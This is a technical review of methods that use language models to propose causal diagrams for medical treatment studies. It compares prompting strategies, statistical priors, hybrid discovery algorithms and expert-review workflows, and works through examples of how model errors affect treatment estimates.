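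In *From Language to Causality*, Marosi, Váradi and Antal have a model write out causal chains several times and merge them into one graph. If the chains contain both A → B and B → A, the researchers compare the probability the model assigned to each statement, and send the pair to a person if the two scores are similar.

This score is a poor measure of causal certainty. It adds up the log probabilities of the words that name the effect, so a long or unusual name gets a low score even if the claim is true. "Stroke" would tend to score higher than "hospital admission for heart failure". Marosi and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 models on 50 topics but counted the edges without checking whether they were correct.

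### Letting the model say "unsure"

Some methods treat a model's uncertainty as a claim that there is no effect. The basic question in Vashishtha and colleagues' study lets the model choose "no causal relationship" if it is uncertain. Batool and colleagues discard uncertain answers along with negative ones. In both cases, the edge is missing from the graph, which means an effect of exactly zero.

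*Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) has the model check its own graph and remove edges that are "correlational, reverse-causal, or weakly justified", and tells it to prefer a sparse graph. These instructions should reduce spurious edges, but a weakly justified edge may be the only sign of a real confounder, and deleting it can do more harm than keeping several useless edges.

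A separate "unsure" option lets the analyst list the edges that receive this answer for experts to review. The option's position should vary between runs, because Huntington-Klein and Murray found that moving it changed many answers.

### Loops

A loop means that at least one answer is wrong or that one variable name covers measurements from different times, but it does not show which edge to change. If the data leave some edges in a loop uncertain, CauTion gives the model the whole loop and has it choose whether to reverse or delete each of those edges. If software deletes an edge without telling the analyst, it hides a contradiction that an expert could have resolved.

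The number of loops does not measure the number of errors. In a graph that joins every pair of 20 variables in the correct order, reversing the edge between the first variable and the last creates 262,143 loops. The thousands of loops that GPT-3.5 produced on the heart-disease diagram could therefore have come from a few wrong answers.

The absence of loops is weak evidence that a graph is right, since even some of the loop-free statin diagrams left out cholesterol.

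### Whether the answers fit one model

Answers without loops can still contradict each other. Jahn and Janzing (2026), in *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility*, ask about each pair whether one variable affects the other, directly or indirectly, and whether something else confounds the two. They then apply three rules:

- The effects must not form a loop.
- If A affects B and B affects C, the answers must also say that A affects C.
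- If the answers imply a common cause of two variables, they must also say that the pair is confounded.

Under these rules, the three answers about smoking, lung damage and respiratory disease are consistent, because "affects" now includes indirect effects. The third rule can also reveal a missed confounder. If a model outputs that severity affects both the dose and stroke, but also that nothing confounds dose and stroke, at least one of these statements must be wrong.

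Jahn and Janzing score a set of answers by how many of them would have to change to satisfy all three rules. The rules assume that effects along different routes do not cancel exactly. Because the exact score is hard to compute, they use an approximation that may be too high but is never too low.

Researchers tested models from 2025 and 2026 on seven national statistics, including literacy, income, smoking and life expectancy. Only one set of answers satisfied every rule, and it included an effect between every pair of variables. Such a set satisfies every rule if it has no loops and marks every pair as confounded, so it would pass even with the variables in exactly the wrong order. Among graphs with no more than two thirds of the possible edges, the best came from Claude Opus 4.6 and needed four changes to satisfy every rule.

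Some of the contradictions may come from the prompt. The prompt limited reports of confounding to cases where most of the correlation had no other explanation, but the third rule applies to confounding of any strength. Analysts using this test should ask about any confounding, however weak.

Jahn and Janzing have a second test, for models that estimate the size of each effect, which needs a table of correlations but no individual patient records. Suppose that age, blood pressure and stroke risk each have a correlation of 0.5 with the other two, and the model gives 0.5 for each of the three effects. If age raises both blood pressure and stroke risk, age must account for part of the correlation between them, so the effect of blood pressure on stroke risk cannot account for all of it. The model's answers could fit the data only if a hidden factor happened to cancel the influence of age.

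Jahn and Janzing treat this kind of implausible cancellation as evidence that some answers are wrong, but passing the test does not show that the answers are right. Many of the models failed, although randomly chosen effects passed on average. The prompt included the correlation table, and a model that gave those correlations as its effects would make the error in the example.

### Giving the model research papers

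Analysts can also let a model search the literature before it answers. Batool and colleagues collected more than 2,500 papers on cerebral palsy and walking, leaving out the two that contained the expert graphs. For each pair of variables, a search tool selected material from the papers, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash decided whether one variable directly affected the other.

One expert graph covers how much energy children use when walking, and the other covers how their gait changes after orthopaedic surgery. The table compares DeepSeek without retrieval to the best retrieval method for each graph. The edge counts follow from the published precision and recall.

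| Graph | Method | True edges found | Spurious edges | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use | No retrieval | 17 of 30 | 15 | 0.548 |
| Energy use | RAPTOR | 29 of 30 | 11 | 0.828 |
| Gait | No retrieval | 15 of 16 | 11 | 0.714 |
| Gait | LightRAG | 13 of 16 | 12 | 0.634 |

On the energy graph, RAPTOR, which retrieves summaries as well as passages, found 12 more true edges and added four fewer spurious ones. On the gait graph, DeepSeek had already found all but one of the true edges, so retrieval could add at most one more. LightRAG found two fewer true edges and added one more spurious edge, a difference too small to show that retrieval made the graph worse.

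Giving the model more text did not always help either. Batool and colleagues tried between 5 and 30 passages per question. With the simplest search method, results on the energy graph were best with 20 passages and worse with 30. They suggest that extra passages may add irrelevant material.

Even with RAPTOR, more than a quarter of the proposed edges were spurious. Search tools look for text about the two variables, and such text often reports only that they are associated, so a paper can lend false support to an edge. For example, a paper may find that children with stiffer muscles use more energy when walking. The stiffness may raise energy use directly, it may do so by changing the child's gait, or a more severe brain injury may cause both. The finding fits all three explanations, but the model may treat it as evidence for a direct edge.

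Batool and colleagues warn about associations, indirect effects, and findings from patients in different clinical conditions, but they did not examine which of these problems caused the spurious edges.

Retrieved papers at least exist, whereas models sometimes invent references. The analyst can ask the model to quote the passage it used for each edge and to state the study's design, what the study adjusted for and whether it measured the likely mediators. A person can then check the model's answers against the paper.

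### Errors that these checks miss

Repeated questions help only if the model's errors vary. In a study with 11 variables, the triplet method gives nine votes on each pair. If each vote had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a majority would be wrong for only about 2% of pairs. But if the model has learned the wrong answer for a pair, all nine votes may agree on that answer.

This happened with omissions in the statin study. None of the 15 diagrams included race, so the analyst would not have noticed the gap by comparing diagrams across four kinds of prompt, two models and three repeats.

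A mistake is even harder to find when it also appears in the literature. A model trained on reports of randomised trials may omit the edge from severity to dose, and retrieval may bring back more reports of the same kind. A second model trained on the same literature may omit it too. The doctors who chose the doses would know that severity affected their choice, and the missing edge might also show in the patient data, since sicker patients would be on higher doses.

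## What patient data can and cannot correct

Patient data can reveal some of a language model's errors, such as a missing edge from severity to dose. But some wrong graphs fit the data exactly as well as the true one, and a wrong graph can fit better when a confounder is missing from the records. Which errors remain also depends on how much weight the analyst gives the model's answers.

### Hard constraints and soft priors

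An analyst can pass an edge to a causal discovery algorithm as a hard constraint, which forces the final graph to contain that edge whatever the data show. The analyst can also ban an edge, which keeps it out of the graph. If a required edge is wrong or a banned edge is correct, adding more patients to the study won't fix the error.

Under a soft prior, a graph only earns a bonus for containing the edge. Many algorithms give each candidate graph a score and search for the highest. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a graph for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity. With a soft prior, the score becomes:

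score = fit − ½ × k × ln n + bonus

The fit is the natural logarithm of the probability of the data under the graph, k is the number of quantities the algorithm has to estimate, and n is the number of patients. *Causal Structure Learning Supervised by Large Language Model* (Ban, Chen and colleagues, 2023) bases the bonus on P, the probability that the analyst assigns to the edge. A graph with the edge gets ln P and a graph without it gets ln(1 − P), so the bonus for including the edge is ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) points.

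### A useless edge in a small and a large study

If an LLM proposes an edge that adds one quantity to estimate but does not improve the fit, the penalty is ½ ln n. The table compares this penalty with two bonuses, using the sizes of the life-support and pregnancy groups as n.

| Patients | Penalty | P = 0.95 (bonus 2.94) | P = 0.99 (bonus 4.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 2.13 | edge stays | edge stays |
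| 3,856 | 4.13 | edge goes | edge stays |

A useless edge stays as long as the number of patients, n, is smaller than the square of P ÷ (1 − P), where P is the edge's prior probability. The threshold is 361 patients for a prior of 0.95 and 9,801 for 0.99. Ban and colleagues set P at 0.99999 in their experiments, which is worth 11.5 points. Removing a useless edge at that setting would take about ten billion patients, so this soft prior is in practice a hard constraint.

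For simplicity, the calculation holds the rest of the graph fixed and assumes that the useless edge leaves the fit unchanged. In real data, chance always improves the fit a little. With a prior of 0.95, the improvement would be large enough to keep the edge in about one in eight studies with 3,856 patients.

An edge can also add more than one quantity to estimate. If all the variables are yes-or-no and the outcome already has three causes, a fourth cause doubles the number of patient groups from 8 to 16. The algorithm then has eight more risks to estimate, and the penalty with 71 patients is 17 points instead of 2.13. Neither bonus in the table would normally be enough to keep the edge.

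The penalty also applies to real edges. With 71 patients and no prior, a linear model drops a real cause if its correlation with the effect, after adjusting for the other causes, is below about 0.24. The threshold falls to about 0.05 with 3,856 patients. This is one reason pruning removed correct edges from the life-support graphs, and it is the best argument for soft priors. A correct prior of 0.95 would keep a weak confounder that the small study's data alone would discard.

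### Directions that fit equally well

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences among their variables. This happens when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not connected. Markov equivalent graphs get the same BIC score in a study of any size.

In the invented example, reversing the edge from severity to dose gives an equivalent graph. The data show that severity and dose are associated but not which one affects the other. The prior alone therefore determines which direction is chosen, and a prior of 0.51 for one direction is enough. If the LLM gets the direction wrong, severity looks like a mediator, the analyst does not adjust for it, and the estimate is −0.2 instead of −0.4. Data from more patients would not correct this error, but the date of the severity reading would, because a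 dose cannot affect an earlier reading.

The data are more informative about the edge from dose to later blood pressure, if they include severity. Sicker patients get higher doses, which lower their blood pressure, so severity and later blood pressure are correlated. If blood pressure affected the dose instead, dose would be a collider between severity and later blood pressure, and the two would be uncorrelated, so the reversed graph fits the data badly.

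However, the algorithm can repair the fit by adding a false edge between severity and blood pressure. The repaired graph fits as well as the true one and has only one more edge, so it scores just ½ ln n lower, the same 2.13 or 4.13 points as for the useless edge. A prior of 0.95 on the reversed edge would keep it in the small study, and a prior of 0.99 would keep it in both. Unlike the useless edge, which did no harm, the reversed edge makes the analyst adjust for blood pressure and miss three quarters of the drug's benefit.

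### Irrelevant, indirect and reversed edges

*Mitigating Prior Errors in Causal Structure Learning* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2023) gives what appears to be the first theory of how wrong edges affect the rest of a graph under hard constraints. It distinguishes three types of wrong edge: irrelevant edges, which connect variables that do not affect each other; indirect edges, which skip a mediator; and reversed edges, which run from an effect to its cause.

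They prove that, with enough data, an irrelevant or indirect edge leaves the other edges in the graph unchanged, apart from directions that the data could not determine anyway. A reversed edge usually causes further errors, as in the blood-pressure example. If the algorithm correctly finds another cause of either variable, it has to connect that cause to both, which makes a triangle. In random graphs with as many edges as variables, at least one of the two variables has another cause about 75% of the time or more.

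Chen and colleagues also measured the effect of wrong edges. They generated random graphs with 20 variables and 20 edges, then forced up to six wrong edges of one type into the learned graph. Without forced edges, the average SHD was 10.0.

| Type of wrong edge | Example | SHD with six such edges |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | smoking → respiratory disease | 12.9 |
| Irrelevant | blood group → smoking | 18.7 |
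| Reversed, skipping a mediator | respiratory disease → smoking | 22.7 |
| Reversed, direct | lung damage → smoking | 27.9 |

Each directly reversed edge caused about three errors. Each irrelevant edge caused about 1.5, more than the theoretical limit of one, which assumes unlimited data. Indirect edges did the least damage, partly because they put the variables in the right order, which helped the algorithm direct other edges.

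This ranking broadly matches how much each type of edge can harm a treatment estimate, since reversed edges can bias a total effect and indirect ones do not. But the theory covers only edges that the model proposes, not a missing confounder, which can be just as serious.

The triangles suggested a way to find reversed edges. Chen and colleagues call a triangle of this kind the smallest quasi-circle, meaning two directed paths that share their start and end but nothing in between. Their check works as follows:

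1. The algorithm builds a graph with the model's edges as hard constraints.
2. Software flags each of those edges that lies in a triangle, reverses it and runs the algorithm again.
3. If the reversed edge also lies in a triangle, the software deletes it and bans any edge between the two variables.

Chen and colleagues report in their introduction that the check removes about 60% of wrong edges and keeps 90% of correct ones. In their detailed results, which cover four published networks with different mixes of right and wrong edges, the averages are about 54% and 90%. The share of wrong edges detected ranged from 37% to 70%. The check lost about 23% of the correct edges on the car insurance network, which has the most edges per variable.

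That loss matters for treatment studies because confounding forms a triangle. Severity affects both dose and outcome, and dose affects outcome. If the LLM correctly proposed severity → dose, the check would flag the edge and reverse it. Reversing the edge would leave the triangle in place, so the check would then delete the edge and ban it. The check would thus introduce a critical error, because the analyst would no longer adjust for severity.

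Chen and colleagues compared their check with soft priors at different levels of confidence. On Alarm, the patient-monitoring network, the algorithm rejected 63% of wrong edges and 42% of correct ones with a prior of 0.6. At 0.99999, the value Ban and colleagues used, it rejected 32% of wrong edges and 30% of correct ones, so a rejection was almost no evidence that an edge was wrong.

### Testing the independences that a graph implies

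An analyst can also test a finished graph without running a discovery algorithm. Every missing edge implies that two variables are independent, perhaps after holding others constant. If the variables are associated in the data where the graph implies independence, at least one assumption is wrong.

For each faulty diagram in the invented example, the next table gives the strongest association that contradicts the diagram and the chance that a standard test at the 5% level would detect that association.

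| Error in the diagram | Variables that should be unrelated | True correlation | 20 patients | 71 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → T is missing | severity and dose | 0.50 | 62% | 99% |
| T → M is reversed | severity and blood pressure | −0.26 | 19% | 58% |
| K appears as a cause of T and Y | admissions and blood pressure, at equal dose | 0.34 | 30% | 83% |
| C → T is reversed | none | – | – | – |
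| An unrelated baseline variable appears as a cause of T and Y | none | – | – | – |

With 3,856 patients, a test would almost certainly detect each of the first three errors, but no test can detect the last two. One of those is harmless, but the other, reversing severity → dose, halves the estimated benefit. If nobody had recorded severity, no test could detect the first two errors either.

In *Causal Models with Tiny Data*, Singh, Mathur and colleagues tried such tests on data from 20 people with dementia in rural and Indigenous communities in Minnesota and Ontario. The nine yes-or-no variables included how far patients travelled from home, how many difficult days they had, and the burden on their caregivers. Experts drew one causal graph, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 each supplied another. The researchers tested whether pairs of variables were independent, holding at most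 one other variable constant.

| Graph | Independences implied | Share compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 113 | 73% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 | 23 | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 67% |

The results don't justify Singh and colleagues' conclusion that tiny datasets can help to validate the independences in a causal graph. With 20 patients, a test misses most moderate associations, so "compatible" often means only that the study was too small to find a conflict. The conflicts it does find are also hard to interpret, because holding a third variable constant spreads the 20 patients over eight cells, an average of 2.5 in each, and the test they used is unreliable with such small numbers.

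These data contain so little information that when the researchers pruned the graphs, deleting edges to improve a score, fewer than three remained in each. The data also could not resolve the clearest disagreement between the experts and the models. The experts drew an edge from caregiver burden to how far the patient travels, and all three models drew it the other way. Singh and colleagues point out that both directions may be true at different times.

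The number of tests also affects the result. A correct graph that implies 113 independences would fail about six tests by chance at the 5% level. A graph that connects every pair of variables implies no independences, so it cannot fail any. An analyst who chose the graph with the fewest failures would therefore tend to choose the one with the most edges.

A fairer comparison is to shuffle the variable names on the graph many times and test each shuffled version against the same data. Every version has the same number of edges, so density gives no advantage. If many shuffled graphs fail as few tests as the original, the original's result is not evidence that the graph is right. If the original does much better, its edges probably reflect something real about the data, but an equivalent graph with different edge directions would do equally well.

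### When the data support a wrong edge

Most of these methods assume that the records include every common cause of the variables. If the records omit one, the data can make a false edge look right.

The false edge from doctors' prescribing habits to the outcome is an example. If nobody recorded severity, prescribing habits and the outcome remain correlated among patients on the same dose, at about −0.19, because a patient who gets a high dose from a doctor who usually prescribes low ones is probably very ill.

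With 71 patients, the false edge improves the fit by about 1.3 points, less than its penalty of 2.13. With 3,856 patients, it improves the fit by about 70 points and the penalty is only 4.13, so the algorithm would add the edge even if the LLM had never proposed it. Bias amplification would then hide the drug's effect.

Some algorithms, such as FCI, allow for missing common causes by marking an edge as uncertain when such a cause could explain it. The resulting graphs are less definite, and in both the dementia and pregnancy studies FCI helped little with edge directions or effects.

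### Methods that limit trust in the model

Ban and colleagues reduced the number of wrong priors by asking GPT-4 only about edges that an algorithm had already found in the data. GPT-4 was much better at identifying the direction of a known edge than at determining whether an edge exists. It gave the correct direction for about 93% of the true edges they sampled from eight published networks, but correctly identified fewer than half of the pairs with no causal connection.

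One method has GPT-4 check the edges that an algorithm finds in the data. If GPT-4 confirms an edge, the method adds no constraint to protect it. If GPT-4 reverses or rejects the edge, the algorithm runs again with that answer as a constraint. On the congenital heart disease diagram, with 2,000 simulated records, this reduced the SHD from about 5 to about 2, whereas an earlier method that used GPT-4's answers about all the variables had raised it to about 8. But the newer method cannot restore an edge that the algorithm missed, and if GPT-4 wrongly rejects a confounder's edge, a hard constraint excludes that edge.

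Three later methods limit the model's influence further: Guess2Graph (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025, *From Guess2Graph*), CauTion (Peng and colleagues) and LLM-CR (Batool, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*).

| Method | Role of the LLM | Guarantee | Tests related to health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess2Graph | sets the order of the statistical tests | finds the right graph with unlimited data, if no common cause is missing | protein measurements from cells, no patients |
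| CauTion | votes where algorithms disagree | no loops | simulated records |
| LLM-CR | contributes to the score of disputed edges | no loops | four clinical diagrams and hospital records |

Guess2Graph gives the LLM the least power. It builds on the PC algorithm, which starts by connecting every pair of variables. PC deletes an edge if the two variables become independent when it holds some of their neighbours constant. In a small study, the order of the tests matters because each deletion changes which neighbours the later tests use. Guess2Graph first tests the edges that the LLM predicts are false, but only a test can delete an edge.

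Hiremath and colleagues prove that one version of the method, gPC-Guess, is on average at least as likely to find exactly which pairs are connected as the same algorithm with a random order, provided the model is right about at least half of the pairs. The proof assumes that the model's errors are independent and equally common for true and false edges. LLMs often violate both assumptions, because their errors can come from the same literature and many models propose too many edges.

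The Guess2Graph experiment with a real LLM used 100 samples from a well-known set of protein measurements. Guesses from Claude Opus 4.1 raised the F1 score for connections by 15%, to about ten percentage points above the algorithms without an LLM. But the model may have memorized this graph. In a memory check for the LLM-CR study, GPT-4o listed all 11 variables in the protein data. Guess2Graph uses the model's guesses only for connections, so it does not help with directions that the data do not determine.

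CauTion runs three algorithms and accepts every pair on which they agree. To estimate the LLM's accuracy, it asks the model about 30 of these pairs and treats the algorithms' answer as correct. It estimates each algorithm's accuracy from its agreement with the others. To set the weights, it subtracts 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss, from each estimate and cubes the result. If the LLM scores 80% and the algorithms 70%, the LLM gets 77% of the weight on disputed pairs. If the algorithms score 90% instead, the LLM's share falls to 30%.

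This calibration assumes that the model is as accurate on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, which are probably easier. The three algorithms also use the same data, so if severity is missing from the records, they may all agree on a false edge. The calibration would then give less weight to an LLM that correctly rejects that edge.

The data also cannot determine the direction of some edges. Two of the algorithms can leave such an edge without an arrow, but the third, CaMML, always picks a direction. CaMML's choice stands unless the LLM has more than half the weight.

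On 5,000 simulated records from Alarm, CauTion with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an SHD of 5, compared with 8 for the best single algorithm. Its SID was 38, which means wrong conclusions for about 3% of the ordered pairs. CauTion also had the lowest SHD on all six test networks with each of six LLMs, from GPT-5.2 to the small Llama 3.1 8B. These results are good evidence that CauTion tolerates a weak model. They provide little evidence about how it handles missing confounders, because the simulated records contained every variable in the true graph.

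LLM-CR builds one graph from data and another from GPT-4o's answers, and keeps the edges on which they agree. For the second graph, GPT-4o first sorts the variables into likely causes, intermediates and outcomes, and lists causal directions that make no sense. It then judges every possible edge ten times. LLM-CR scores the disputed edges, giving a weight of 40% to the BIC, 25% to a test for more complicated associations, and 35% to GPT-4o's judgment. That judgment counts for less when GPT-4o's repeated explanations differ in meaning.

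LLM-CR puts the three parts on a common scale before adding them, which keeps any one of them from dominating but also removes much of the advantage of a large study. Under an ordinary soft prior, the data outweigh the bonus as the number of patients grows, whereas LLM-CR keeps the language model's weight at 35% regardless of the number of patients.

The clinical results were mixed. The table shows F1 scores for GES, the data-only algorithm inside LLM-CR, and for the full method.

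| Diagram | Records | GES alone | LLM-CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use in cerebral palsy | 2,157 | 0.502 | 0.805 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1,000 | 0.335 | 0.881 |
| Coma, from a 1984 medical diagnosis program | 5,000 | 0.571 | 0.978 |
| Gait | 2,000 | 0.786 | 0.683 |

Adding the LLM greatly improved the results on three diagrams but worsened them on the gait diagram, where using the data alone had already worked well. An analyst without an expert graph could not tell in advance whether the LLM would improve or worsen the results.

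The study had no expert graph to compare with for its records from 4,630 hospital patients, so it tested how well the variables that LLM-CR linked to lung cancer could predict the disease. LLM-CR scored 0.784 at ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance, and the next best method scored 0.645. A consequence of lung cancer can predict the disease as well as a cause can, so this score measures prediction and not causal correctness, as the study acknowledges.

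### Whether the model should decide any edge

CauTion and LLM-CR let the model directly influence which edges the final graph contains. In Guess2Graph, the model can affect a small study's result by changing the order of the tests, but only a test can delete an edge. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, argue that an LLM should not influence whether an edge exists or which way it points, even through a soft prior.

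One argument is that LLMs learn to predict each word from the words before it, which is different from learning which variables cause which. That may explain why models confuse association with causation, but it isn't evidence of how often they do. In tests by Ban and colleagues, GPT-4 was mostly right about the direction of true edges.

They also object to adding a bonus to a statistical score, because the fit term grows with the number of patients and the bonus does not. This is normal and even desirable in Bayesian statistics, where evidence should gradually outweigh prior belief. The BIC approximates the logarithm of a probability, so adding the logarithm of a prior probability makes sense. The objection is fair for scores that do not approximate a probability. It is also fair to doubt the prior itself, since P is often a number the analyst picked rather than a measured accuracy.

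Wu and colleagues' experiment is more persuasive. They gave GPT-4 background text for 14 small published networks and used its answers as soft priors. When the text came from general sources such as Wikipedia, most of the wrong edges remained. Carefully edited text reduced the errors, but only because the researchers had added correct causal statements to it. An analyst with a new question does not have such statements to supply.

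Wu and colleagues would still let an LLM help search for a good graph. It could propose a starting graph, suggest changes and help remove loops, but they would choose the final graph using a score based only on the data. They report that this search did better on standard networks than traditional algorithms and other LLM methods.

In practice, it is hard to keep the LLM's judgments from determining parts of the final graph. The proposed procedure starts by removing pairs from the search if the LLM considers a causal relationship very unlikely. If those pairs stay out, that judgment becomes a hard ban. The starting graph can also determine directions. Markov equivalent graphs have equal scores, so if a search begins with dose → severity and reversing the edge gives an equivalent graph, the reversal does not improve the score, and the LLM's guess may remain in the final graph.

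A strict version of their rule would leave such edges without an arrow. In the invented example, the analyst would have two estimates, −0.4 if severity affects the dose and −0.2 if the dose affects severity, and could choose between them by checking the date of the severity reading. For edges that neither dates nor data can settle, the analyst needs someone who knows the disease and how doctors at the hospital chose the treatment.

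## Putting the proposed edges to experts

Clinicians may know things that are not in any patient record, such as why doctors at their hospital give some patients a higher dose. Whether this knowledge gets into the diagram depends largely on what the analyst shows them and lets them change. Most published workflows let experts delete a proposed edge, but at least one does not let them add a missing variable.

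### A workshop without a language model

Rodrigues and colleagues built their diagrams of online consultations without an LLM, so their workshop is a useful standard of comparison. The participants worked in three mixed groups, each with a facilitator and a prepared list of questions. The plan had four phases:

1. Brainstorming: each group lists the outcomes it expects from online consultations and the factors that determine who uses them.
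2. Refinement: each group takes one outcome. The facilitator starts with a diagram that connects every pair of variables and asks which arrows the group can rule out.
3. Exposition: the research team shows participants the diagrams it has drawn from the literature and asks for criticism.
4. Reconciliation: the team combines all the diagrams and sends the result to participants to check.

One of the prepared questions was how confident participants were that two variables were not causally related. If a graph starts with every arrow in place, an arrow is missing only because someone decided to remove it.

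The workshop groups spent the refinement phase naming confounders, so the research team had to settle the remaining arrows afterwards. The team had expected participants to draw, but people new to causal diagrams found this hard, so the facilitators drew while participants talked. Exposition took place by email, and few participants replied. Rodrigues and colleagues recommend spreading the phases over several sessions, with one person to lead the discussion and another to draw.

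Where the literature and the workshop disagreed, the team kept every confounder from either source. This rule guards against omissions, but it also keeps false confounders. If a literature diagram had shown a collider as a confounder, participants could have objected only by email. The team did not compare the final diagram with an independent reference, so the best evidence that the workshop helped is that participants named two confounders the literature search had missed.

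### Keeping experts' answers separate

In a group discussion, a confident speaker can settle an edge before others have thought about it. *Building causal models in pain research* follows the same four phases but begins by collecting ideas from each participant separately. It also keeps the three diagrams from the literature, researchers and people with chronic pain apart until the end.

For *Central venous catheter infections*, researchers drafted a diagram from published studies and their own earlier work. They recruited doctors and nurses from Australia, Japan and France, interviewed them one at a time for about 45 minutes each, then presented the findings at an online workshop. Including clinicians from several countries helps show which edges depend on local practice, but a study that uses one hospital's records also needs someone who has worked there.

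In a Delphi panel, each expert rates every edge alone, sees a summary of the group's ratings and then rates the edges again. Experts can change their minds without contradicting a senior colleague in public. The repeated rounds take time, so a panel is better suited to a short list of disputed edges than to all 66 pairs in a 12-variable diagram.

Independent reviewers can still make the same mistake if they follow the same faulty rule. In *Constructing Directed Acyclic Graphs (DAGs) to Inform Tobacco Cessation Intervention Research*, which applies Ferguson and colleagues' literature-based procedure, two reviewers separately extracted edges from each study by looking for statistically significant relationships. Even careful reviewers using this rule could agree on an edge that reflects only confounding, and they would miss a real effect that a small study had failed to detect.

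### Choosing among finished graphs

Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues, in *Marrying LLMs with Domain Expert Validation for Causal Graph Generation*, proposed in 2024 that experts should choose from several candidate graphs. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Four causal discovery algorithms each produce a set of connections from the data.
2. An LLM gives each connection a direction and a written reason. The researchers were designing the prompt to work with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA.
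3. Software estimates the effect of each edge and tests how sensitive the estimate is.
4. An expert reads a report on all the graphs and selects one.

The report gives the expert more to judge than a diagram alone, but choosing a whole graph is a crude way to correct an edge. The four candidates may contain different errors, or they may all share one, because the same LLM supplies the directions for all of them. If the LLM reverses the edge from dose to later blood pressure in all four, the expert has no correct graph to choose.

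The sensitivity tests are unlikely to reveal such an error. Estimating an edge's effect requires assuming that the rest of the graph is right, and an edge that runs backwards can still have a large and stable estimate. Castelnovo and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs testing on real datasets.

### Reviewing one edge at a time

*CausalChat* (Zhang, Kota and colleagues, 2025) gives the reviewer much finer control. The reviewer draws a graph or starts with one that an algorithm has learned from data, then clicks on any edge that looks doubtful. For an edge between A and B, CausalChat asks GPT-4 ten questions, five about whether A causes B and five about whether B causes A. In each set, one question is general and the other four cover the combinations of higher and lower values, such as whether a higher A causes a lower B.

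CausalChat asks GPT-4 to rate each claim from 1 to 4, repeats every question ten times, and keeps the most common rating. The reviewer sees the ratings for the two directions as opposing bars, along with GPT-4's written reasons and a chart of possible confounders and mediators. The reviewer can then set the edge's direction, delete the edge, or add a confounder or mediator. Dotted lines mark additions not yet checked against data.

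This display could reveal the problem with blood pressure in the drug example. GPT-4 would probably give high ratings both to "higher blood pressure causes a higher dose" and to "a higher dose causes lower blood pressure". Two long bars would suggest that blood pressure should appear in the graph at two dates. CausalChat instead splits the graph into two versions, one for each direction. For a treatment study, one graph with two dated readings is usually better, because the analysis may need both.

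Zhang and colleagues tested the tool with three experts in health policy, exposure science and environmental epidemiology. Each expert worked separately on a graph of opioid deaths in US counties that had two edges without a direction and one that pointed the wrong way. All three corrected the graph. They liked the tool, but two doubted the quality of GPT-4's citations, and there was concern that users would treat its answers as the final truth. One expert asked for a warning that some edges might be missing or reversed.

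A second test used six students with no training in epidemiology. Each student resolved three edges with a statistical score, then three with GPT-4's text answers, then three with a simpler version of CausalChat. They got 5 of 18 edges wrong with the score, 7 with the text and 1 with CausalChat. All six used the tools in that order, so practice may explain some of CausalChat's better result. The students also chose which edges to resolve at each stage. Zhang and colleagues think the students left the hardest edges until last, which would make the CausalChat result more impressive.

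The students' average confidence rose from 2.5 with the score to 3.3 with GPT-4's text, but they made no fewer errors. Analysts should therefore not treat a reviewer's confidence as evidence that the LLM's explanation helped.

### Using data to choose the questions

Reviewers can save time if they look first at the places where a diagram conflicts with the data. Ankan and Textor (2025), in *Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery*, propose a loop that works in this way:

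1. Software tests the current diagram for pairs of variables that need an edge and for edges that seem unnecessary.
2. It ranks the missing edges by how much each would improve the diagram's fit to the data.
3. The expert decides which way a new edge should point, or removes an unnecessary one.
4. The software tests the revised diagram again.

If an LLM had left out the edge from severity to dose, the software would find that the two are strongly associated. The association alone wouldn't give the edge's direction, but the expert would supply it by explaining that doctors assess severity before they choose a dose.

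In simulations, this approach began to outperform algorithms that use only data once the expert gave the right direction in at least two out of three cases. That is a modest requirement, since guessing would be right half the time. Ankan and Textor also built a trial version in which an LLM replaces the expert. Ban and colleagues' tests suggest that GPT-4 might meet the requirement for familiar variables. But if the same LLM drew the original diagram, its second answer is not an independent check.

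The main weakness is that the expert sees only the pairs that the tests pick out. The software would not flag a reversed edge from severity to dose, because the fit would not change. In a small study, it may also flag a real but weak edge as unnecessary, and the expert should be free to keep it.

*Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) instead picks the question whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the diagram. It starts with many possible diagrams, each with a probability based on the data, and asks the expert about a pair of variables. The expert can say that A causes B, that B causes A or that neither directly causes the other. The method treats each answer as evidence that might be wrong, so one mistaken reply does not fix an edge permanently. In tests on artificial graphs, protein measurements and gene experiments, it recovered directed effects better when the number of questions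 was small. None of these tests involved clinicians reviewing a treatment study.

### Clinicians correcting a draft by GPT-4

Zahoor, Constantinou and colleagues (2025), in *Causal insights into gestational diabetes mellitus*, used an LLM's draft in a real clinical project. They had records of 1,808 women with gestational diabetes, which is high blood sugar that begins in pregnancy, from a maternity hospital in Cork, Ireland. They built the diagram in stages:

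1. GPT-4 proposed edges after receiving only the names of the variables.
2. The researchers searched for studies of each proposed edge, using the variable names and the term "risk factors". They removed edges with limited or inconclusive support.
3. Two clinical specialists separately reviewed the remaining edges. Each had the draft diagram, a list of the edges and, where available, a summary of the evidence for and against them.
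4. The specialists met to discuss their differences and agree on a final diagram.

The clinicians removed an edge from having had a large baby to diabetes, and one from weight change to diabetes, over concerns about direction and confounding. The first edge is plausible because a large baby in an earlier pregnancy helps to predict diabetes, but the baby's size may itself be a result of high blood sugar in that pregnancy.

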